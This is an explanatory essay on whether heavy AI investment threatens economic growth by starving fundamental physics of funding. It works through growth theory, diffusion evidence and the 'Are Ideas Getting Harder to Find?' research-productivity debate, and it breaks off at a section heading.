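# Scientific Breakthroughs, Economic Growth, and Whether AI Investment Displaces Fundamental Physics

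## The argument and the economic terms it uses

Some people argue that investment in artificial intelligence (AI) endangers economic growth by depriving fundamental physics of funding. This argument combines an old question in economics with a recent dispute over research budgets. Economists have long asked what keeps living standards rising over decades, and many answer that new ideas do. Physicists often add that such ideas eventually come from discoveries about how nature works. Since 2023, companies and governments have put very large sums into AI, raising fears that some of this money comes at the expense of physics.

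Two British funding decisions from 2026 illustrate the dispute. In February, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) published its first AI strategy, backed by £1.6 billion over four years, the largest single investment area in its plans. In July, the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), the UKRI body that funds particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics, confirmed that it would not fund an upgrade to LHCb, a detector at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, as Banks reported in *Future of UK physics threatened by ‘ruinous’ funding cuts* (2026).

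People on both sides appeal to growth. UKRI presents its AI spending as a way to turn scientific excellence into economic advantage. Paul Howarth, president of the Institute of Physics, told Banks's magazine that the physics cuts put future growth at risk. The physicist Tara Shears of the University of Liverpool said that if basic physics is cut, industry loses skilled people, then the innovations it would have built on, and eventually growth stalls, according to 文 (2026), *英国物理学家和天文学家对经费削减感到愤怒*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Nature*. UKRI's own explanation of the cuts, in *STFC details outcomes for future physics projects*, lists energy costs, exchange rates, staffing costs and an expanded portfolio, but not AI. In November, the Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi joined the scientists asking the government to reverse the LHCb decision, according to Times Higher Education's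 *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal* (2026).

### Five premises and a conclusion

Shears's reasoning runs from physics to growth. The worry about AI adds several more steps, and the whole chain looks like this:

1. Sustained growth needs a continuing flow of new ideas.
2. Those ideas depend in the long run on discoveries in basic science, physics included.
3. Discoveries are getting costlier, so research effort must keep rising.
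4. AI investment is drawing money, people and machines away from fundamental physics.
5. AI will not itself make up the loss.

Therefore AI investment endangers long-run growth.

The conclusion depends on each of premises 1, 2, 4 and 5. Premise 3 makes the problem more serious, because it implies that even a level budget means falling behind. Without it, a cut to physics would still mean fewer discoveries, but a level budget would do no harm.

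Critics may therefore reject the conclusion for different reasons. An economist may accept that invention matters over centuries but think that the next few decades depend more on spreading existing technology, which puts premise 1 in doubt over the period most governments care about. Someone else may agree that physics is losing money but blame ordinary austerity, and so reject premise 4, the causal claim that physics would have kept the resources if AI had not drawn them away. Someone impressed by AI systems' recent work in mathematics may doubt premise 5.

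### Growth per person

"Growth" in this argument means growth in output per person. To measure it, economists take gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, correct it for inflation and divide it by the population. If output and population both rise by 1%, the economy is bigger but output per person is unchanged.

Small differences in the yearly growth rate matter because growth compounds. If an economy produces $40,000 per person, growth of 1% a year raises that to about $80,000 after 70 years, while growth of 2% raises it to about $160,000. One extra percentage point, sustained for roughly a lifetime, therefore leaves people twice as rich as they would otherwise have been. As a rule of thumb, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the number of years output takes to double.

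The economist Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize for his work on ideas and growth, ran this kind of sum backwards. *Draft for comment*, an essay on growth theory written for the Roots of Progress website, reproduces his calculation. If income was $40,000 a head in 2000 and had grown by 2% a year for the previous thousand years, a person in the year 1000 would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year in modern purchasing power, far too little to survive on. Growth of around 2% a year must therefore be fairly recent, and premise 1 is about what keeps it going.

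### Labour, capital and total factor productivity

Output per person can rise because a larger share of the population works or because people work longer hours, though both have a limit. It can also rise because each worker has more capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. Economists call the resulting growth in output per worker, with technology unchanged, capital deepening. Finally, people can produce more with the same labour and equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures this as output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists usually use it as a stand-in for the level of technology.

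Robert Solow, another American Nobel laureate, put these pieces into one equation in the 1950s:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is TFP. The exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how strongly output responds to capital. Economists usually estimate it from the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, which is very roughly a third. Because the two exponents add up to one, doubling labour and capital together doubles output. For example, adding a second car factory and workforce identical to the first doubles the number of cars produced. If $\alpha$ is one third, doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26%, and the next doubling, which takes twice as much new capital, raises it by another 26%.

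Dividing by the number of workers and converting to growth rates gives the equation behind growth accounting:

$$\text{growth of output per worker} = \text{growth of TFP} + \alpha \times \text{growth of capital per worker}$$

If output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 1.5% a year and $\alpha$ is one third, capital deepening accounts for a third of 1.5, or 0.5 percentage points. The other 1.0 point is TFP growth. Economists do not observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as whatever capital and labour leave unexplained, then set it to 1 in some starting year and track it from there.

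Solow estimated how much capital and technology each contributed to the growth of US output per worker from 1909 to 1949. Output per worker more than doubled, while capital per worker rose by only about 30%, which on its own would have raised output per worker by roughly a tenth. He attributed 87.5% of the increase to technology and 12.5% to capital. The result surprised his colleagues, because economists had mostly thought that growth came from accumulating capital.

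Theory also suggests that capital cannot sustain growth on its own. Equipment wears out, and as each worker has more of it, upkeep takes a larger share of the extra output, until nothing is left for adding more. Better technology delays that point by making additional equipment worth buying. In the worked example, the half-point from capital deepening would therefore not last long if TFP stopped growing. This is why economists can credit technology with sustaining growth even in years when much of the measured increase comes from new machines.

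TFP is still an awkward measure of science. Because it is a remainder, it includes the effects of better management, the movement of capital from badly run firms to well-run ones and, in some versions, the education of the workforce. It also includes errors in measuring output. A rise in TFP is evidence that people are using their labour and equipment better, but an economist cannot tell from TFP alone whether scientific research contributed.

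### From discovery to use

People in this debate often confuse invention, innovation and diffusion. An invention is the first working version of something new, innovation is bringing it into commercial use, and diffusion is its spread to people, firms and countries that do not yet use it. For the shipping container, the invention was a standard steel box that a crane could lift from a lorry straight onto a ship. The innovation was the first commercial service to carry such boxes, and diffusion was the slow rebuilding of the world's ports to handle them. Diffusion can raise a country's TFP for years without any new inventions, which matters a good deal for premise 1.

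Research is classified separately, by purpose. Basic research is done to understand why things behave as they do, with no particular use in mind. Applied research is also done to gain new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim. Development turns existing knowledge into products and processes. These labels describe what the researchers intended, so basic research may turn out to be extremely useful or never useful at all.

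Fundamental physics is a narrower category. It covers research on the basic laws and constituents of nature, that is, particle, nuclear and gravitational physics, cosmology, and related theory. It excludes condensed-matter physics (the study of solids and liquids), optics and other fields closer to practical application, even though much of their work is basic research. LHCb clearly belongs in the category. According to Physics World's *CERN upgrade to LHCb experiment threatened by UK funding cuts*, the experiment measures small differences in the behaviour of matter and antimatter, in the hope of explaining why the universe contains so much more matter. Other projects in STFC's portfolio are harder to classify. A radio telescope, for example, may be used for cosmology one month and to study ordinary stars the next.

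The boundary matters for premise 2 because even if modern industry owes a great deal to physics, it may not owe much to fundamental physics. AI funding also doesn't all go to applied work. UKRI points out that today's systems grew out of decades of curiosity-driven research in mathematics, computer science, neuroscience and linguistics.

Romer's work also helps explain why discoveries of this kind depend on public budgets. Most goods, such as bread, are rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Ideas are nonrival, because any number of people can use the same one at once. A patent can keep others from using an idea for a while, which lets a company earn back what it spent on research. But nobody can patent a law of nature, and physicists publish what they find. Economists call the benefit of research to people other than those who paid for it a spillover, and in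 fundamental physics nearly all of any economic benefit is spillover. Governments fund this research because private firms have little reason to.

### Where the debate came from

The economic half of the argument grew out of a dispute about stagnation. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had grown rich on low-hanging fruit, such as free land, powerful new technologies and clever children whom schools had not yet reached, and that it had picked most of this fruit by the 1970s. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University made a longer and more pessimistic case in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). In his account, electricity, the internal-combustion engine and running water changed daily life between 1870 and 1970 in ways that could happen only once, and later advances in computing affected a smaller part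 of it. They differ most about the future, since Cowen expects growth to recover eventually and Gordon sees no new wave of inventions of comparable size. On one reading, a lost physics discovery would therefore matter less now than a century ago if Gordon is right, but could be the one that revives growth if Cowen is right. Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists gave the pessimists their best-known evidence in 2020, when they reported that research effort had risen steeply without a matching rise in growth.

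Physicists also criticized their own field for reasons unrelated to AI. In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), Lee Smolin argued that theorists had made no advance comparable to the Standard Model, the theory of known particles and forces that took shape in the 1970s, and he partly blamed the field's concentration on string theory. In *Lost in Math* (2018), Sabine Hossenfelder argued that a preference for beautiful equations had misled her colleagues. CERN's major discovery of 2012, the Higgs boson, confirmed a prediction from 1964. Funders may take this disappointment as a reason to spend elsewhere, but physicists at LHCb take it as a reason to build the upgrade, which would test whether the asymmetries they measure fit the Standard Model or require something beyond it.

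With the AI boom, the expected 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta reached more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The companies' combined guidance was a little over $640 billion in January, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and had risen to $720–740 billion by October. Not all of this spending is on AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud-computing division, which also does much besides AI.

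The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September. At that rate, roughly two hours of their spending would cover the entire LHCb upgrade, which cost about £150 million across all countries. But the companies' money belongs to shareholders, while STFC's comes from taxpayers, so money Microsoft saved on a data centre would not go to CERN. An argument for premise 4 has to focus on the areas where AI investment and fundamental physics do compete: government research budgets, the job market for people with physics training, and the supply of computing hardware.

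## Whether growth needs a steady supply of new ideas

The usual case for premise 1 starts from Solow's model, which shows what happens to an economy that keeps investing while its technology stands still. Suppose each worker's output equals the cube root of the equipment that worker has, so $y = k^{1/3}$, where $y$ is output per worker and $k$ is capital per worker. Every year people save 20% of output and spend it on new equipment, while 5% of the existing equipment wears out. The number of workers stays the same. Capital per worker then changes each year by

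$$\Delta k = 0.20\,k^{1/3} - 0.05\,k$$

An economy that starts with one unit of capital per worker passes through these stages:

| Capital per worker | Output per worker | New equipment | Worn-out equipment | Growth of output in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.0% |
| 6 | 1.82 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.4% |
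| 8 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% |

Wear rises in proportion to capital, but saving rises only with the cube root of capital, so replacing worn-out capital takes a growing share of saving. At eight units of capital, replacement takes all of the saving and growth stops. The economy approaches that point slowly, with output per worker reaching about 1.7 after thirty years and 1.9 after sixty, so investment alone can keep an economy growing for a generation or more.

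Saving more only raises the level at which output per worker stops growing. If people save 30% of output, output per worker ends up at about 2.45 instead of 2. Even if they saved everything, it would stop at about 4.5. Economists call this a level effect, a lasting change in how rich the economy is at each date. In this model, higher saving cannot produce a growth effect, which is a lasting change in how fast the economy grows.

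Better technology can keep output per worker growing. If TFP rises by 10%, output immediately rises by 10%. People save part of the extra income, which pays for more equipment, and output ends up about 15% above where it started. If TFP instead rises by 1% every year, output per worker eventually grows at a steady 1.5% a year. Capital deepening supplies the extra half a percentage point, as in the earlier growth-accounting example.

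Solow's result holds only as long as production needs people, because diminishing returns set in when each worker can use only so much equipment. Charles Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford University, describes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) a model by Joseph Zeira in which machines gradually take over the many tasks that make up production. As they do, the exponent on capital rises from one third towards one. If machines did everything, output would rise in proportion to capital, and saving alone could sustain growth. There was little sign of this in the twentieth century, when capital's share of income stayed roughly stable through decades of automation. Inventors would also have to develop the machines first.

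### Why ideas escape the limit

Solow took technology as given. Romer's 1990 explanation of where it comes from rests on nonrivalry, which means that one person's use of an idea doesn't reduce what is available to others. Jones points out that a million workers need a million computers but only one spreadsheet program. The Roots of Progress essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* quotes Romer's contrast between resources, which people must divide among themselves, and ideas, which everyone can use in full.

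A second car factory can use the same car design as the first. In Solow's equation, doubling capital and labour is therefore enough to double output, and if TFP doubles as well, output quadruples. Economists call this increasing returns, and it is why an idea becomes more valuable as its market grows. Suppose a company could spend $10 million to develop a method that saves each customer $5. With one million customers, the method would save only $5 million and wouldn't be worth developing. It would save $500 million if there were a hundred million customers, for the same development cost.

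Nonrivalry also weakens premise 1 when it is applied to a single country. As Jones notes, nobody thinks that Luxembourg or Singapore grows only through its own researchers' ideas, because countries eventually benefit from ideas produced all over the world. If physicists at CERN learned something useful from an upgraded LHCb, British companies could read about it even if British taxpayers had not contributed. The need for new ideas therefore applies to the world economy as a whole, though Britain might still lose trained people or early access by not contributing.

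None of this guarantees that new ideas will remain as easy to find, and Jones himself assumes in his growth equation that each proportional improvement takes more research than the last.

### New combinations of old ideas

Premise 1 also leaves open what a new idea is. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman modelled invention as combining existing ideas, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. In this model, the number of ideas can grow without anyone discovering a new law of nature. Suppose there are 100 ideas, which make 4,950 possible pairs, and one pair in a hundred is useful. Once inventors have tried every pair, they have about 150 ideas. These make over 6,000 untried pairs, which yield another 60 or so ideas. Two rounds later the total passes 600.

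Possible combinations of existing ideas soon outnumber what anyone could test. Weitzman concluded that the main limit on growth is people's capacity to turn promising combinations into something usable, which takes laboratories, engineers and money. The chance that a combination succeeds may also fall as inventors use up the obvious pairs. If it falls fast enough, the number of successful combinations no longer grows explosively.

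The shipping container fits Weitzman's picture well. Steel boxes, cranes, lorries and ships all existed before anyone combined them into a system that transformed world trade. That system could reasonably be called a breakthrough, yet it needed no scientific discovery. In debates about physics funding, people often use "breakthrough" for both an advance in understanding nature and an invention that changes the economy, so evidence that growth needs inventions can be mistaken for evidence that it needs discoveries. Premise 1 concerns economically useful ideas of any kind, and their link to basic science is a separate claim, premise 2.

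Discoveries still matter when growth comes from recombining ideas, because an entirely new idea can be paired with every existing one. It adds 100 possible pairs when inventors already have 100 ideas, and 1,000 when they have 1,000. The transistor, which came out of research on the physics of solids, went into radios, hearing aids, computers and eventually telephones. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, argues that tinkering tends to stop producing improvements when people don't understand why their techniques work. So a halt to discovery might do little damage at first but a good deal later.

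### How far existing ideas could carry growth

Most people live in countries that do not yet make full use of existing technology. These countries can grow quickly by adopting it, which economists call catch-up growth. South Korea's income per person rose by about 6% a year between 1960 and 1988, enough to double every twelve years, while incomes in the countries with the most advanced technology grew by about 2%. A country with a quarter of American income per person needs about 35 years to draw level if it grows four percentage points faster than the United States. Not every country draws level. Japan's GDP per person, for example, reached 86% of the American level in 1995 and then fell back.

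In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn followed 15 technologies, including ships, electricity and personal computers, across 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster, but at the average pace countries would still be adopting this year's inventions in about 2071. Comin and Hobijn attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries to differences in adoption.

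A technology's arrival in a country is only the first stage of its adoption. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the delay before technologies reached poor countries had shrunk over two centuries, while the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people used them had widened. A country may have had electricity for a hundred years and still have factories that lose power every afternoon. There, a reliable grid would raise output far more over the next twenty years than discovering a new particle would.

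Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies similar reasoning to national power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he argues that countries gain a lasting economic lead by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry, more widely than their rivals do, and that inventing it first or dominating one prominent industry matters less. Germany led the world in chemicals at the end of the nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardized parts. American colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could use these methods. In the 1980s Japan excelled at electronics, but the United States trained far more software engineers and benefited more from computers.

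If Ding is right, a government worried about national decline should probably spend its next pound on training engineers rather than on frontier science. But he compares how well countries used inventions that were available to all of them, such as machine tools, so his cases cannot show how any of those countries would have grown if nobody had invented them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how soon society feels the effects. AI may well help chemists find new drugs faster, but every drug must still go through clinical trials that take years. They would rather redesign the trials than accept the delay, and they ask what prevents drugs from being tested by computer simulation. A better way of running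 a trial is itself a new idea in Romer's sense, since any number of hospitals can copy it. Ideas in this sense therefore include much of the organizational change that people contrast with invention when they argue for diffusion.

### What American growth consisted of

Even a country at the frontier can grow for a long time from sources other than new ideas, and Jones estimated how much the United States has done so. American GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, which he breaks down roughly as follows:

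| Source | Percentage points a year | What eventually limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.5 | Time spent in school cannot rise forever |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Better allocation of talent and capital | 0.3 | Gains end once people and money are in their best uses |
| A larger share of workers doing research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100% |
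| Growth in the number of workers, and so of researchers | 0.3 | Continues only while the population grows |

Capital deepening is missing from Jones's accounting because he measures capital relative to output, and that ratio has barely moved since 1950. He therefore attributes the growth from extra equipment per worker to whatever made the equipment worth buying, which in the Solow example is rising TFP.

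The education figure is based on average schooling rising from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, a bit under one year per decade, with each additional year raising a worker's output by 5% to 7%. The 0.3 for allocation is much less certain. Jones bases it on research suggesting that falling discrimination against women and Black Americans added that much to yearly growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010, because more people could do work that suited their abilities. He treats the remaining 1.0 point as the contribution of ideas and divides it between the two rows about researchers by assuming that 10% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 3%.

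He calls every source except population growth "inherently transitory" because each one has a ceiling. American educational attainment has already levelled off. If the others did too and nothing replaced them, growth would fall from 2% to 0.3% a year, and incomes would take over 230 years to double instead of 35.

Research accounts for half of the total growth in the table, which is a difficulty for supporters of diffusion. Education, employment and allocation together supplied one point of growth a year, and the largest of the three has stalled. But Jones cannot observe ideas directly. His 1.0 point for research is what remains after he subtracts everything else, so it includes American firms catching up with their competitors' best practice as well as new inventions. The true share of new ideas may be well under half.

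Jones allows that these transitory trends could continue for another 50 or even 100 years. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as full-time researchers, and women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. He calculates that if the development of China, India and other countries multiplied the number of researchers by between three and seven, that could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth over a century. The added researchers would raise growth by producing more new ideas, so the calculation supports the view that talent matters more than any particular budget line, but not the view that growth can do without invention.

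### The United States in 2026

The American economy appears to be a counterexample, because it is growing fast while companies invest heavily in buildings and machines. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The first official estimate was 3.4%, with investment in information-processing equipment rising at a rate of 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

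These figures cover a single quarter and depend on how statisticians adjust for inflation. Much of the later upward revision to investment came from new price data for software (IANS, *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc*, 2026). GDP also rises when people work more hours. Output per hour, a better guide to living standards, rose by 2.4% over the year (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). That is only slightly above the average of 2.2% since 1947.

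A data centre can raise GDP through the work of building it, the extra equipment people have once it opens, and the better ways of working it makes possible. Only the last counts as TFP growth.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who was Barack Obama's chief economic adviser, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate the effect of building data centres. Americans are spending about 2.5% of GDP a year on data centres and the equipment in them, which is 1.3% of GDP above the earlier trend. Yet he found that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. He assumes that foreign suppliers provide three quarters of the additional goods, and imports do not count towards American output. Including the spending encouraged by higher share prices brings the figure to about 0.6%. Outside computing and data centres, private investment has fallen as a share of GDP.

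Furman's simulation leaves out what the equipment produces once it is running, which can be estimated roughly. The total US capital stock is worth around three times annual output, so additional investment of 1.3% of GDP raises it by a little over 0.4% a year. With a capital exponent of one third, that adds about 0.15 percentage points to output growth. Growth accountants would get a higher number because they give more weight to equipment that must pay for itself within a few years. Even three times the 0.15 points would leave most of the 2.4% unexplained.

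New ideas about how to use AI do not yet explain much of the recent pickup in productivity growth either. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues judged AI's effect on overall productivity growth to be small so far and attributed the pickup mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread, though they expect large and persistent effects eventually. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026), Cakir Melek and Miller found that a few industries account for most of the improvement since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have seen faster productivity growth, but AI adoption explains little of the overall shift.

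In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed company executives, who reported that their gains from AI came mainly from new products and stronger demand, and less from cutting costs. The measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived. Most of their firms rent AI from a provider and own little additional capital, so capital deepening is happening mainly at the companies that run the data centres.

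On the evidence so far, the boom has added to growth mostly through construction spending and some capital deepening, and only slightly through TFP. But this growth still depends on ideas. When a chip is twice as fast, statisticians count it as roughly twice as much capital, so the work of chip designers and process engineers appears as capital deepening at the companies that buy the chips. Without decades of improvement in chip design and manufacture, the same spending would buy very little computing power.

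Solow's arithmetic also applies to the AI boom. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that AI investment will average about 3.6% of GDP a year until 2032, a larger share than the railway or electrification booms took. If chips last five years, a fifth of them need replacing every year. A growing share of even this spending would go to replacing old chips, and its contribution to growth would fade without better chips or better uses for them.

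### Premise 1 restated

Premise 1 therefore holds only with qualifications. As long as production needs human labour, output per person at the world's technological frontier cannot keep growing indefinitely without new ideas. These ideas may come from any country, and they may be new combinations of old ones or new ways of organizing work. Without new ideas, a country can still grow for several decades by spreading existing technology, educating more people and putting talent to better use, and a country far behind the frontier can grow quickly that way.

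## Research productivity and how it is measured

Premise 3 is that discoveries are getting more expensive. Most people who make this claim rely on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, a 2017 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. Jones is the same Charles Jones who divided American growth into its sources. The paper compares how much research went into an area with how fast the area improved, for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the whole American economy. According to the published version's summary, research effort is rising substantially while research productivity is "declining sharply".

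### Dividing growth by effort

The method starts from an accounting identity:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective research effort}$$

Research productivity is the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, such as total factor productivity (TFP) or crop yields, divided by research effort. If 100 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% a year, each accounts for 0.02 percentage points of growth. If it later takes 400 researchers to achieve the same 2%, each accounts for 0.005 points, and research productivity has fallen by three quarters. Because this is a definition, it cannot explain why the ratio changed.

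Many growth models assume that research productivity is constant, which means that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed rate forever. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to test this assumption.

Effective research effort is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million when a skilled worker earns $20,000, and $60 million decades later when a skilled worker earns $100,000. Its budget has grown sixfold, but the number of people it could hire has risen only from 500 to 600, so its effective research effort has grown by 20%.

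Adjusting research spending only for inflation can make research productivity appear to fall when it hasn't. If 1,000 researchers keep an economy growing at 2% a year, and their pay also grows by 2% a year after inflation, they will cost twice as much after 35 years. An economist who adjusted only for consumer prices would see spending double while growth stayed the same, and would wrongly conclude that research productivity had halved. Dividing spending by the researchers' wage instead gives 1,000 researchers in both years, so measured productivity stays constant.

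Bloom and his co-authors use the average income of American men with at least four years of college as the wage. They count money spent on equipment as the number of researchers it could have hired.

### The case of Moore's Law

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of 35% a year compounded continuously, or 41% from one year to the next. Bloom and colleagues treat the rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided by the wage of skilled workers.

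Research effort rose 18-fold over the period while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. It declined 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and chip makers would now be multiplying the number of transistors on a chip more than 500-fold every year.

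The figure of 18 depends on which research is counted. Companies such as IBM and Toshiba do much besides making chips, so the economists used patents to estimate how much of their research concerned semiconductors. Even at Intel, the semiconductor share of patents fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Applying the patent adjustment to every company reduced the rise in research effort to 8-fold. Other reasonable choices gave 11-fold and 26-fold.

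Bloom and his co-authors included companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild, because leaving out the early leaders would exaggerate the rise in research. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, and a calculation based on Intel alone shows a 347-fold fall in research productivity.

Research productivity in chips fell fast, but chips are not an especially difficult area for research. Research productivity fell by about 0.2% for every 1% improvement in chip density, compared with more than 3% for every 1% rise in TFP in the economy as a whole. Bloom and his co-authors suggest that companies kept adding researchers despite the diminishing returns because chips are so useful across the economy.

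### Crops, medicine, companies and the whole economy

The other cases use the same ratio with different measures of output and effort. Some of the main results are:

| Case and period | Output | Research counted as effort | Effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | Chip and equipment makers' research | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
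| Corn, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Seed research only | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Seed research and crop protection | Up 5-fold | Down 12-fold |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Seed research and crop protection | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Number of approvals | Drug companies' research | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold |
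| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | Published clinical trials | Up 16-fold | Down 23-fold |
| Listed companies, three decades | Growth in sales | Each company's own research | Up 4-fold | Down 9-fold |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Growth in TFP | All spending on intellectual property | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |

Bloom and his co-authors counted public and private research on corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Research productivity fell by 6% a year on average when only seed research was counted, and by about 4% when research on pesticides and herbicides was included. On this broader measure, research productivity for cotton rose.

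In medicine, the economists measured research output in absolute amounts instead of as a percentage growth rate. For drugs, they counted the new ones American regulators approved each year. By this measure, research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, before approvals picked up. For diseases, they estimated the years of life saved by multiplying the share of deaths the disease causes, the years of life lost per death, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes a quarter of deaths, 12 years of life are lost per death, and the death rate falls by 2%, the gain is 0.25 × 12 × 0.02 = 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people.

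"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical research effort by counting scientific publications or clinical trials. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. Research productivity in cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, so it can improve for a while before it declines. The medical figures are probably the paper's least reliable, because publication counts also rise when each scientist publishes more, and deaths from heart disease also fall when people stop smoking.

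The economists used company data to check whether the case studies were typical. Among 469 listed companies followed over three decades, research effort rose nearly fourfold and research productivity, judged by sales growth, fell ninefold. Research productivity rose in 12% to 22% of companies, depending on the sample, and stayed roughly constant in fewer than 5%. The baseline excludes decades in which a company's sales shrank. Including such companies, with their growth set to a minimum of 1%, made the fall eightfold. Young companies often grow fast for reasons besides research, so some of the decline may reflect companies ageing.

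For the whole economy, effort means spending on what the national accounts call intellectual property, which is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, books and films. This effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, mostly because effort rose. The decline averaged slightly over 5% a year. At that pace, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

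The economy-wide and case-study results are open to different objections, and each helps address the objections to the other. One possible explanation for the economy-wide figures is that researchers are spread over more and more products. If 1,000 researchers work on ten products and later 10,000 work on 100, each product still has 100 people improving it. The case studies are evidence against this explanation, because research effort rose many times over within single products such as corn.

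The opposite objection is that every field eventually runs out of ideas while new fields keep opening up. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, an online critique from 2021, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues note that economists writing a century or two ago would have had to study gears, relays or vacuum tubes, and could not have foreseen the transistor. But the economy-wide figures include growth from new fields, and they also show research productivity falling. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge that if all the additional researchers had gone into improving existing products, the small, constant number who create new ones might be as productive as ever. They think this unlikely, since a growing population would normally supply more researchers of both kinds.

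### Which unit to count ideas in

Nobody can count ideas directly, so Bloom and his co-authors define an idea as whatever raises output by a constant percentage. Guzey and his co-authors object that the conclusion depends on this definition. In their example, wheat yields start at 100 bushels an acre and grow by 3% a year. Forty years later, with the same number of researchers, they grow by 2% a year, so research productivity has fallen by a third in percentage terms. But yields have reached 270 bushels by then, and 2% growth adds 5.4 bushels a year, compared with 3 at the start. Research productivity measured in bushels has therefore risen by 80%.

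Measured research productivity for chips depends heavily on what one idea is assumed to add. In absolute numbers, transistor counts grew more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over that period.

Romer called steady percentage growth "more like an assumption than a result" of his model, as *Draft for comment* recounts, and he chose it partly for convenience. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the working paper, asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and his co-authors concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

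Guzey and his co-authors also accuse Bloom and his co-authors of inconsistency for measuring gains in crop yields as percentages and gains in life expectancy in years, though both have risen in roughly straight lines. In the reply printed with the critique, Bloom and his co-authors say that ideas have no natural unit and that they care about exponential growth because rising living standards depend on it. They add that if research effort has to grow exponentially just to produce straight-line gains, exponential gains are harder still.

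The reply is convincing on growth. A country with an income of $40,000 a head that adds $800 a year is growing at 2%. At $80,000, the same $800 is only 1%. Premise 3 is part of an argument about growth rates, so percentages are the relevant unit. However, they are a poor guide to how many discoveries researchers make, and the title will mislead readers who take "ideas" in its everyday sense.

### TFP as a measure of innovation

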